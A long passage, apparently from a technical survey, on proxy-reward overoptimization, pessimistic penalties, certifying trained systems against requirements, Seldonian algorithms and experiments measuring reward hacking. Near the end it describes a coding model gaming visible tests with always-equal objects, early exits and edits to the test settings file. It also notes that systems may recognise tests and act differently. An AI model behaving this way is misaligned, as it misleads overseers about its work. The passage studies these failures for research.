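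Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n with three training algorithms, PPO, GRPO and DPO, on summarising posts and giving safe answers. At every KL divergence they tested, best-of-n came close to the largest possible gain in proxy reward, while the training algorithms fell well short. At the high end of the KL range, this took best-of-n almost 10,000 answers per prompt. The experiments measured only the proxy reward, not a separate true reward. A method that gains more proxy reward for the same KL divergence may also start exploiting the proxy's errors at a lower divergence.

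### Coverage and pessimism

A penalty would protect better if it reflected how uncertain the proxy is about each answer. Suppose that a developer knows the proxy's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on answers from the base policy. For any other policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi,R)|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\Big].$$

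The coefficient $C^\pi$ equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. It measures coverage. A low value means that the base model's answers include many that the policy would give.

In the example, $\varepsilon^2=0.001\times13^2=0.169$. Always giving c has $C=5.03$, so its true return is within 0.92 of its proxy return of 2, and is therefore at least 1.08. Always giving d has $C=1{,}000$, so its true return is within 13 of its proxy return of 3. The lower limit is −10, which is also its actual true return. A developer who ranks policies by these lower limits prefers c to d without knowing anything specific about d.

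This is pessimism, and a regret bound follows from it quickly. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest lower limit, and let $\pi^*$ be any other policy. Then

$$J(\hat\pi,R)\ge J(\hat\pi,\tilde R)-\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\ge J(\pi^*,\tilde R)-\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\ge J(\pi^*,R)-2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}.$$

The bound depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy $\pi^*$. A developer who simply maximises the proxy needs good coverage of every policy that training might choose, including always d. Since the base policy has $C=1$, the pessimistic policy is also never more than $2\varepsilon$ worse than the base policy.

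No method can do much better. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any method of choosing answers and nearly any level of coverage $C$, some true reward and some proxy with error $\varepsilon$ give the method a regret of at least $\frac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$ against some policy with that coverage.

In practice, it is easier to subtract a multiple of the chi-squared divergence than to compute these limits. With a penalty of $\frac\lambda2\chi^2$, the optimal policy is

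$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\max\Big\{0,\frac{\tilde R(y)-\nu}{\lambda}\Big\},$$

where the cut-off $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\lambda=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ balances caution against lost reward. With always c as the comparison, this gives $\lambda=0.183$ and $\nu=1.09$. The policy then gives c 99.0% of the time and d 1.0%, for a true return of 1.87, and never gives a or b. A KL penalty can make a and b rare only with a large $\beta$, which multiplies the odds of d against c by $e^\beta$. The chi-squared penalty multiplies those odds by only 2.1.

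### Learning directly from comparisons

In practice, $\tilde R$ is learned from a finite set of comparisons. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $e^{R(y)}/(e^{R(y)}+e^{R(y')})$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this assumption to train a policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal KL policy so that the reward becomes $\frac1\beta\log z$ plus a constant, where $z=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$. The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

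*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$. The extra term comes from a chi-squared penalty and makes the probability of a high-reward answer grow in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. If rewards span a range of 3 and the penalty weight is 0.5, the optimal policy makes no answer more than about 7 times likelier than the reference model does, up to a constant, whereas the limit for DPO is about 400.

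They prove that with $n$ comparisons and a suitable penalty weight, the regret against a policy $\pi^*$ is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$V e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true reward, $V$ bounds the rewards that the policies imply, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Again only the coverage of $\pi^*$ matters, whereas the corresponding results for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example in which no penalty weight lets DPO match their method.

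The bound describes how regret scales but is a poor guide to how much data to collect. If one answer is much better than another, people nearly always prefer it, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ reflects this. It is about 400 when $R_{\max} = 3$, and because the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, offsetting it takes about 160,000 times as many comparisons. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the optimal penalised policy exactly, and the best penalty weight depends on the coverage of $\pi^*$, which the developer may not know.

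In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed another remedy, which adds an ordinary supervised loss to DPO so that the model also learns to imitate answers from the base policy. Up to a constant, the added term is the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi)$. It strongly penalises a model for abandoning base answers but only weakly penalises it for making a rare answer common. A policy that gives d half the time and otherwise follows the base policy has a reversed KL divergence of 0.69, a usual KL divergence of 2.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 250.

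According to Huang, Zhan and colleagues, the combined method has a regret bound that depends only on the coverage of $\pi^*$, but the proof requires the set of possible policies to be convex. This means, roughly, that any average of two policies in the set must also be in the set, which isn't true of language models with a fixed architecture. They show that this kind of guarantee fails without convexity.

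A single reward may not explain people's choices, for example if different groups disagree. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instead work with the probabilities that people prefer one answer to another. They consider every set of probabilities within a chosen distance of the estimates and look for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate. If the true preferences lie within that distance, the policy's true win rate is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case one. The developer has to choose the distance, and in the paper's measure, 0.0032 is enough to turn a 52% preference into a 48% one.

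### Pessimism when choosing an answer

Best-of-n has its own regret bound, which explains why more samples eventually hurt. Omitting constant factors, Huang, Block and colleagues prove that its regret is at most

$$R_{\max}\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n,$$

provided that $n$ is large enough. More samples reduce the first term because they are more likely to include a good answer. They increase the second because best-of-n moves further from the base policy as $n$ grows, and its own coverage coefficient can reach $n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$. The best compromise has a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and they prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is about 0.01, ten times the order that pessimism achieves. Best-of-n does reach the better rate if $\pi^*$ makes no answer much likelier than the base policy does.

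Their alternative to best-of-n applies the chi-squared penalty while the model is answering. The method draws $N$ answers from the base policy and uses their proxy rewards to estimate the cut-off $\nu$. It then draws new answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to $\max\{0,\tilde R(y)-\nu\}$, and returns the first accepted answer. The number of samples affects only how accurately the method approximates the penalised policy, while $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a fixed $\lambda$, the regret bound holds however many answers the developer draws. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, but the accuracy of the pessimistic method did not fall.

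Both the guarantee and the choice of $\lambda$ require knowing $\varepsilon$, which is hard to estimate when the error comes from rare answers. In the example, all of $\varepsilon^2$ comes from d. A developer who scores only 100 base answers will probably miss d, estimate $\varepsilon$ as 0 and set $\lambda$ to 0 as well. The method then applies no pessimism, and its target policy always gives d. The theory for learned rewards replaces this estimate with a bound that shrinks with more comparisons, but only if the reward model can represent the true reward.

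### Repairing the proxy with feedback

Optimising the proxy can find such errors faster than sampling from the base policy, since a model trained fully on the proxy gives d on its first attempt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this to repair a proxy. They learn a correction from comparisons between the trained policy and a reference policy, and add it to the original reward.

One comparison rarely determines the correction. If a person prefers c to d, either raising c's reward or lowering d's would explain the choice. The training loss therefore adds two terms to the usual fit to the comparisons. The first keeps the correction near zero for pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. For pairs that it ranked wrongly, the second keeps the correction near zero on the preferred behaviour, so that the change falls on the rejected behaviour. In the example, comparing d with a, b and c would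 push d's reward below 0 and leave the others unchanged, and the repaired proxy's optimum would be c. Both terms shrink over time, in case the original proxy has other kinds of faults.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if a round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, its true return is at least the reference policy's. If it were worse, the comparisons would have counted against it, and the corrected reward would have led to a different policy. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, that people compare every pair of possible trajectories without error, and that they judge by regret instead of total reward. A separate theorem bounds the total regret over all rounds for a variant that explores more widely, assuming returns are linear in known features. The version in their experiments doesn't explore in that way, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

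The researchers tested the method in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic and a small gridworld, not on language models. It produced better policies than the reference policy and, in all four simulations, matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. They generated the comparisons from the known true reward with some random noise, so the tests don't show how the method copes with consistent human errors. When they trained for longer on the repaired insulin reward than they had during the repair, the true return eventually fell. The theorem rules out a reversal only between the final policy and the reference policy, and longer training can reach behaviour that nobody has compared.

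## Certifying a trained system on independent requirements

Once a system is trained, its developer can test its behaviour directly instead of relying on the proxy reward. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a theory of such tests called Aligned-PAC learning. It builds on "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard mathematical theory of learning from samples. Aligned-PAC learning represents what people want as a large population of separate requirements rather than a single true reward. The question is whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets ones it has never encountered.

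### Many requirements in place of one reward

Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so a developer might train a car to imitate human drivers. But many humans roll through stop signs, and rare events barely affect the average loss. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the human did. If the human steers round an obstacle and the model gave a 50% chance to hitting it, the loss in that scene rises by 0.69. If such scenes are one in ten thousand, the average loss rises by only 0.00007. The model can offset that by predicting lane position slightly better on wide roads, and so score better than a safer model.

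Developers already deal with this by writing several criteria, and Aligned-PAC formalises the practice. A requirement is a triple $(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)$: a loss function, a distribution of cases and the highest acceptable average loss. (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call it a "proxy", but it is not a proxy reward.) One requirement might limit imitation loss on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in hazardous scenes. A distribution $\mathcal T$ over requirements represents the whole intention, and the violation probability of a system $\pi$ is

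$$\mathbb P_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(\pi,x)]>\tau\Big].$$

Once the car meets the imitation requirement, better imitation gets no further credit, so it can't compensate for collisions. The hazard requirement can also have a large weight in $\mathcal T$, no matter how rare hazards are on the road.

The violation probability treats narrow and gross failures alike. To measure how well success in training carries over, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the squared excess over the threshold instead. Write $r_t(\pi)$ for the system's expected loss on requirement $t$, with all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. The misalignment gap is

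$$G(\pi)=R(\pi;\mathcal T)-R(\pi;\mathcal T_{\text{tr}}),\qquad R(\pi;\mathcal Q)=\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal Q}\big[\max\{0,\,r_t(\pi)-\tau_t\}^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal T_{\text{tr}}$ gives equal weight to each training requirement. If a car meets all its training requirements but exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on a tenth of the population, the gap is $0.1\times0.09=0.009$. A car that fails both groups equally badly has a gap of 0, so a small gap is reassuring only if the car also does well on the training requirements.

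### Estimating the gap

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw $N$ fresh requirements from the population and $N$ from the training set, run $k$ new cases on each, and subtract one average squared excess from the other. Taking $N=\lceil 8\log(4/\delta)/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ and $k=\lceil1/\varepsilon\rceil$ is enough to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap with probability $1-\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that means 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 cases across both sets. But an accuracy of 0.1 is too coarse to detect a gap of 0.009. An accuracy of 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million cases.

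This many cases are necessary because the estimate is biased upward. Suppose that a system's loss on some requirement is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is 0.5, so the system exactly meets the requirement. With two cases, both losses are 1 a quarter of the time, which gives a squared excess of 0.25. Otherwise the estimate is 0, never negative, so its average is 0.0625 instead of 0. With $k$ cases the average is $1/(8k)$. Testing more requirements reduces the estimate's variance but not its bias. The biases in the two groups of requirements don't necessarily cancel either.

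The multilevel estimator achieves the same small bias with fewer long tests. It starts with a rough score based on one case per requirement, then adds corrections. The correction at level $j$ is the squared excess computed from $2^j$ cases of one requirement, minus the average of the squared excesses computed from each half of those cases. In the example above, the one-case score averages 0.125 and the first correction averages −0.0625, which add up to the average two-case score, 0.0625. Adding corrections up to level $J$ gives the same average as testing every requirement with $2^J$ cases.

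This takes fewer cases because the errors of the two halves largely cancel. The variance of a correction falls by a factor of about four per level while the number of cases it uses only doubles, so the long tests need far fewer repetitions than the short ones. The total number of cases then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^3$.

For most purposes, this reduction in the number of cases is only theoretical. With the constants in the published proof and $\delta=0.05$, the multilevel estimator uses about 4 million cases at $\varepsilon=0.1$, far more than the simple one. It uses fewer only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0015, and at that threshold both methods need roughly 20 billion cases. Less conservative constants might make it useful at larger $\varepsilon$.

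In general, no estimator can improve on the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate, for either cases or requirements. The proof for requirements uses a population in which the system always meets some requirements and always fails the rest, and supposes that training happened to include only requirements it meets. The gap then equals the proportion of requirements in the population that the system fails. Estimating this proportion to within 0.01 is at least as hard as distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 53% of the time, even if the exact score on every sampled requirement is known.

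### The pass-all certificate

A developer who only wants to know whether failures are rare can use a cheaper test. It draws $n$ requirements from the population, runs $k$ fresh cases on each, and accepts the system only if its average loss is within the threshold on every one. Let $\gamma$ now stand for a margin instead of the discount factor. To certify that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of requirements are missed by more than $\gamma$, take

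$$n=\Big\lceil\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil,\qquad k=\Big\lceil\frac{\log 2}{2\gamma^2}\Big\rceil.$$

With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$, this gives 120 requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases.

The proof has two steps. First, if the system misses a requirement by more than 0.1, it passes 35 cases with probability at most $e^{-2\cdot35\cdot0.01}\approx0.497$, by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from its expected value. The test therefore catches such a failure at least half the time. Second, if the system misses more than 5% of requirements by that much, each requirement drawn has a chance of more than $0.05\times0.503=0.025$ of exposing it, so the chance that it passes all 120 is below $(1-0.025)^{120}$, which is just under 0.05.

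Catching half of the bad requirements is enough, so nobody has to judge each requirement accurately. Developers can also trade the number of requirements against the number of cases for each. If good requirements are hard to write, the same proof works with 64 requirements and 150 cases each.

Under this procedure, a system that badly misses more than 5% of requirements passes at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a particular system which passed has a 95% probability of being good. If a developer submits 1,000 systems, 990 of them bad, and 5% of the bad ones pass, then about 50 bad systems and at most 10 good ones are certified, so most certified systems are bad.

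Failing the test doesn't prove much either. Suppose there are 120 prompts, each with the four possible answers from the running example and a requirement that at most 1% of answers be d. The base policy gives d in 0.1% of answers, so it meets every requirement. But with 35 sampled answers per prompt, a single d makes up 2.9% of that prompt's sample, which is over the limit. The base policy has a 98.5% chance of giving at least one d in all 4,200 answers, so the test would almost always reject it.

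The margin also matters when failures are rare but serious. A system that gives d in 9% of answers to every prompt always exceeds the 1% limit, but by less than the margin of 0.1. The theorem does not cover such a system, although the test would almost certainly reject it. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes 3,466 cases per requirement and 415,920 in all. A certified system could also fail up to 5% of requirements completely, including the most important ones.

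### Meeting every training requirement

Before testing, developers have to train a system that meets the requirements they know about. Minimising the average loss doesn't ensure this, because gains on easy requirements can outweigh failures on hard ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua adapt boosting, which trains repeatedly and each time puts more weight on whatever went badly.

The procedure starts with equal weights on $n$ training requirements. In each round, it trains a model to minimise the weighted loss and tests the model on a fresh case for each requirement. It then multiplies each requirement's weight by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the observed loss minus the threshold and $\eta$ is a learning rate, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. After $B$ rounds it returns all the models, and each new task goes to one of them at random.

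The guarantee has two assumptions. Some single model must meet almost every requirement in the population with a slack of at least $\gamma$. And for every weighting that comes up, training must find a model whose true weighted loss is within some $\xi<\gamma$ of the best possible. With $\rho=\gamma-\xi$ and $\eta=\rho/2$, the random mixture then meets every training requirement with a slack of $\rho/4$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

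$$B\ge\frac{32\log((n+1)/\delta)}{\rho^2}.$$

This is because, if the models kept failing a requirement, its weight would grow exponentially until training had to address it. With 120 requirements, $\rho=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 24,933 rounds of training. That may be feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model, at least if each round requires training from scratch.

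The guarantee also covers only the average over the mixture. Suppose one driving model has a loss of 0 at stop signs and 0.4 in hazards, and another has the reverse. An equal mixture has a loss of 0.2 on each and meets thresholds of 0.25, but the model driving any given journey fails one of the two requirements. The theorem does not cover unseen requirements, so the mixture still has to pass an independent test.

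### A few decisive questions

Brown and colleagues' driving test for robots checks ε-value alignment. They looked for the smallest set of questions that keeps the chance of passing a misaligned robot and the chance of failing an aligned one below chosen limits.

Short tests are possible if the robot is rational, meaning it always chooses an action that is best under some reward function of its own. For the four answers, it is enough to ask whether the robot prefers c to a, c to b and c to d. A rational robot that answers yes to all three questions always gives c. A robot that maximises the proxy fails the question comparing c with d.

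When there are many states, Brown and colleagues assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. Each comparison between a best action and a worse one then becomes a linear inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. They call the region where all the inequalities hold the aligned reward polytope, and every rational robot whose weights lie inside it is exactly aligned. Many inequalities are redundant, so the test can be short. In one gridworld, where the goal is worth 50, ordinary cells −1 and water −50, the test needs only two questions: whether the robot would rather go to the goal than cross more ordinary cells, and whether it would rather cross ordinary cells than water.

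They also prove that a tester can establish ε-value alignment with two questions across infinitely many environments that share the same states and true reward. However, the tester must be able to build arbitrary environments and read the robot's entire optimal policy in each.

The rationality assumption matters most, because it lets a tester infer behaviour everywhere from a few answers. Brown and colleagues prove that without it, no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment, even in a small environment, because a policy that chooses at random might happen to pick a good action every time the tester looks. In a simulated driving task where the tester asked about preferences, one test achieved perfect accuracy with only six questions. The researchers had generated those preferences from a known reward, though, and accuracy was 72% in a pilot study with real people's preferences.

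These short tests are hard to apply to current systems because a language model whose output states a preference for c may still sometimes produce d. The pass-all certificate requires thousands of cases but no assumptions about why the system behaves as it does.

### Bounding violations of a stated constraint

Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, build the test into training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, start from a function $g$ that measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values counting as unacceptable. An algorithm $a$ that turns data $D$ into a system $a(D)$ must satisfy

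$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the data, so this constrains the training algorithm and not any one system. The user states what counts as undesirable, and the algorithm's designer has to ensure that the bound holds.

UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes the usual design. The algorithm splits the data in two, chooses a candidate system using the first part, and tests the candidate's safety on the second. If the evidence is insufficient, it returns "No Solution Found". For example, it could accept a language model only if none of 299 fresh answers is d. A model that gave d in more than 1% of its answers would pass at most 5% of the time. The base policy would pass about 74% of the time.

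Thomas and colleagues tested the approach by predicting the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05, with a probability of about 95%. In simulations of insulin dosing, a new treatment had to cause no more low blood sugar than the existing one, which is a version of the requirement to do no worse than a base policy. A standard algorithm often violated this constraint, although its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never violated it in 200 trials, and it could improve on the existing treatment with three to six months of data.

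*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the method to language models and uses an upper confidence bound on unsafe behaviour as the final test. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the systems it returns but can't regulate one that somebody else has trained. The pass-all certificate works for any fixed system, whoever trained it, but can only be used to accept or reject that system.

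Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Aligned-PAC goes a little further, since a developer can test a system on requirements that played no part in its training, but someone must still have included those requirements in the population.

### Who writes the requirements

Every Aligned-PAC guarantee is relative to $\mathcal T$. If $\mathcal T$ leaves out a tenth of what people care about, a system that violates 5% of the listed requirements could violate up to 14.5% of the full set. Near-duplicates also distort the result, because a thousand variants of one requirement look like broad coverage. A sample can also miss an important requirement that has a low weight. If the rule against deleting users' data has a weight of 0.1%, a sample of 120 requirements has only an 11% chance of including it. It would be sensible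 to test such a rule separately, for instance with a Seldonian constraint.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, and they warn that it may share blind spots with the system under test. An AI judge that computes the losses could share them as well. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same one is

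$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose a system accepts 5% of false claims and its judge accepts 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors would raise this to 2.9%, and one of 0.26 would still raise it to 2.2%.

Those two correlations are averages, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. Gorbett and colleagues measured them using one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activations. With that method, choosing a judge from another family reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another method the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models judged fixed claims, so the experiments don't show how often a model would omit a requirement. Using more capable models may not help, since *Great Models Think Alike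 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Some errors shared by two models can be detected without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses their errors.

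### Using the test more than once

The certificate requires the developer to fix the system before drawing the test requirements. A developer whose system fails will want to repair it and try again. Even with fresh requirements each time, 20 bad systems that each have a 5% chance of passing give a 64% chance that at least one passes. Setting $\delta$ to 0.0025 for each test restores the overall guarantee, but each test then needs 240 requirements instead of 120. If the developer fixes all 20 systems before drawing any requirements, it can test them all on the same 240.

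Sharing a test set isn't safe if the developer uses the results to design the next system, which may then fit the test set but not the population. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that repeated adaptive use of a test set easily leads to this, and gives a method for limiting what each result reveals. Reuse is still limited, because according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad candidates this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the test set.

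Fresh requirements don't help if the system can recognise a test and behave differently during it, as some current models can. The theorem then bounds the system's failures only on cases that look like tests, which may differ from the cases it meets in use.

### How many training requirements are enough

Developers can use validation to check whether a system has generalised to new requirements, but not to determine how many training requirements would have made this likely. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave that question open. It is difficult because training selects the system for doing well on the training requirements.

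Simple counting arguments give hopeless numbers. If a developer could compute the exact loss on each requirement, a standard bound for a finite set of possible models would apply. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, estimating the violation probability to within 0.05 would take more than two trillion training requirements. Control engineers have a better bound for problems in which the acceptable solutions form a convex set. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) quotes it as

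$$N\ge\frac2\varepsilon\Big(\log\frac1\beta+d\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of variables to choose and $\beta$ is the chance that the bound fails. At $\varepsilon=\beta=0.05$, a controller with ten variables needs 520 sampled constraints. A billion variables would need 40 billion, and training a neural network isn't a convex problem anyway.

A more promising approach counts how many data points the result depends on. *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) considers learning algorithms that would return the same result from a small subset of their data. Let $k$ be the size of that subset plus the number of other data points on which the result fails. With $N$ data points, the probability that the result fails on a new one is at most $k/N$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$, at any fixed confidence level, and this bound doesn't include the number of parameters.

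Requirements could take the place of data points. Suppose a system trained on 1,000 requirements would have come out the same if trained on only 8 of them, and fails 3 of the others, so that $k=11$. An explicit bound that Garatti and Campi quote from earlier work limits its violation probability to 6.5% with 95% confidence. The developer would need to know exactly whether the system meets each requirement, which testing a finite number of cases can't establish. The training method must also satisfy a stability condition: if a given subset isn't exactly the one the result depends on, adding another requirement can't make it so. Existing wrappers give any learning algorithm this property, but the bound is useful only if the subset is small, and nobody has shown that it would be for a large model trained on thousands of varied requirements.

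## Turning a theorem into an experiment

The theorems about proxy rewards depend on assumptions. An experiment can test whether a particular training run meets those assumptions and, if it doesn't, measure what happens to the true return.

### Planning the test

Researchers start by restating the theorem as a claim about quantities they can measure. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound becomes the claim that the true return is higher than the base policy's at every level of optimisation pressure where the proxy gain, in standard deviations, exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$.

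The experiment also needs a stand-in for the true reward, such as a larger set of hidden tests. Training must never have access to the stand-in, even indirectly, as happens when researchers use scores on the hidden tests to decide when to stop training or which run to publish.

The next step is to estimate the quantities that the theorem assumes. Researchers can estimate the correlation by scoring a sample of base answers with both rewards. They should estimate the chi-squared divergence from the optimised policy's answers, because base samples rarely contain the answers that contribute most to it. In the running example, if a policy gives answer d 12% of the time, that answer contributes 14.4 to a coverage coefficient of about 18. To check for a power-law tail, researchers can calculate the average amount by which rewards above a threshold exceed it, and see whether this average keeps growing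 as the threshold rises.

The researchers then vary the optimisation pressure from none to well past the point where they expect the true reward to start falling, since a single trained model could lie on either side of a peak. They also need to repeat each run with different random seeds. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, found this critical for judging how well an intervention works.

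Experimenters should write down which result would count against the claim before they look at the hidden scores. Otherwise they can nearly always find a stopping point at which the true return looks good.

### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to use best-of-n sampling to write code, with a set of visible tests as the proxy. The four answers correspond to four kinds of program the model writes. The stand-in for the true reward is a set of hidden tests that also check whether the user's data survives.

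The team scores 100 base answers with both sets of tests. As calculated earlier, there is a 90% chance that none of them is d, in which case the two scores agree perfectly and the team estimates $r=1$. The threshold is then zero, so the team claims that best-of-n never does worse than the base policy, whose true return is 0.69. The team will test values of $n$ up to 256 and reject the claim if the true return at any of them is below the base policy's with 95% confidence, after allowing for the number of values tested.

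Best-of-n is convenient because the formula given earlier bounds its chi-squared divergence, so the team doesn't have to estimate it. The table gives the expected results. Its third column uses the true correlation of 0.88, which the team doesn't yet know.

| $n$ | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Gain needed if $r=0.88$ | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.55 | 1.48 |
| 16 | 1.64 | 1.30 | 1.78 |
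| 64 | 1.74 | 2.69 | 1.26 |
| 128 | 1.81 | 3.83 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 1.95 | 5.43 | −0.71 |

The claim is false at $n=128$ and $n=256$, but the drop is much smaller at $n=128$ and so harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it in a single comparison at 95% confidence, the team would need about 80 selected answers at $n=256$ and about 5,500 at $n=128$. A team that stopped at $n=16$ would have seen only improvement and kept its wrong estimate of the correlation.

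Since the proof is correct, the team now looks for a false assumption. To select 80 answers at $n=256$, it drew 20,480 base answers, of which about 20 have a proxy reward of 3. Each of those scores −10 on the hidden tests. Adding them to the sample in the right proportion lowers the estimated correlation from 1 to 0.88. With $r=0.88$, the bound covers only $n=4$ and $n=16$, where the true return did improve. The theorem's conclusion holds, and the false assumption was $r=1$.

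If the true return had fallen at $n=16$ even with the corrected correlation, the team would have had to suspect a flaw in the experiment, such as draws that were not independent, or an error in the proof. At $n=64$ the bound gives no guarantee, so the good result there is not evidence for the theorem.

### Early experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran one of the first systematic sweeps in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed proxies for four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then made the agents more capable, for example with larger networks or longer training. Reward hacking appeared in five of the nine settings. In some of these, the true return fell sharply once capability passed a certain level, so a sweep with widely spaced levels could miss the change. Laidlaw and colleagues later reused three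 of the environments to test their penalty for leaving the base policy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton moved the question to language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They dealt with the missing true reward by making one. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward and labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels and served as proxies. Write $x$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gain in the large model's score fitted

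$$x(\alpha-\beta x)\ \text{ for best-of-n},\qquad x(\alpha-\beta\log x)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $x=\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it is gone at $e^2\approx7.4$ times the KL divergence at the peak. A developer who had measured the peak could therefore estimate how much room was left, as long as the curve still held that far out.

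In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty didn't give a higher true score at the same KL divergence. This fits the theory in the section on learned rewards, where a KL penalty does little to stop a rare bad answer from becoming common.

In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in the true score with DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues showed that a chi-squared penalty could remove this fall in best-of-n sampling. The 2022 curves give the true score as a function of distance from the base policy alone, but experiments with hidden tests have since shown that a model's training history matters too.

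### Hidden tests during training

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, on programming problems. The proxy reward was the fraction of visible tests passed. The test program had three known weaknesses. A solution could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or change the test program's settings file. A more complete set of tests, hidden from training, stood in for the true reward. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the hidden tests, and hacking counted as sustained once its rate was at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations.

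The proxy score climbed to 0.86. The hidden score peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while sustained hacking began around step 164. A developer watching for hacks would have noticed the problem about 60 steps after the peak.

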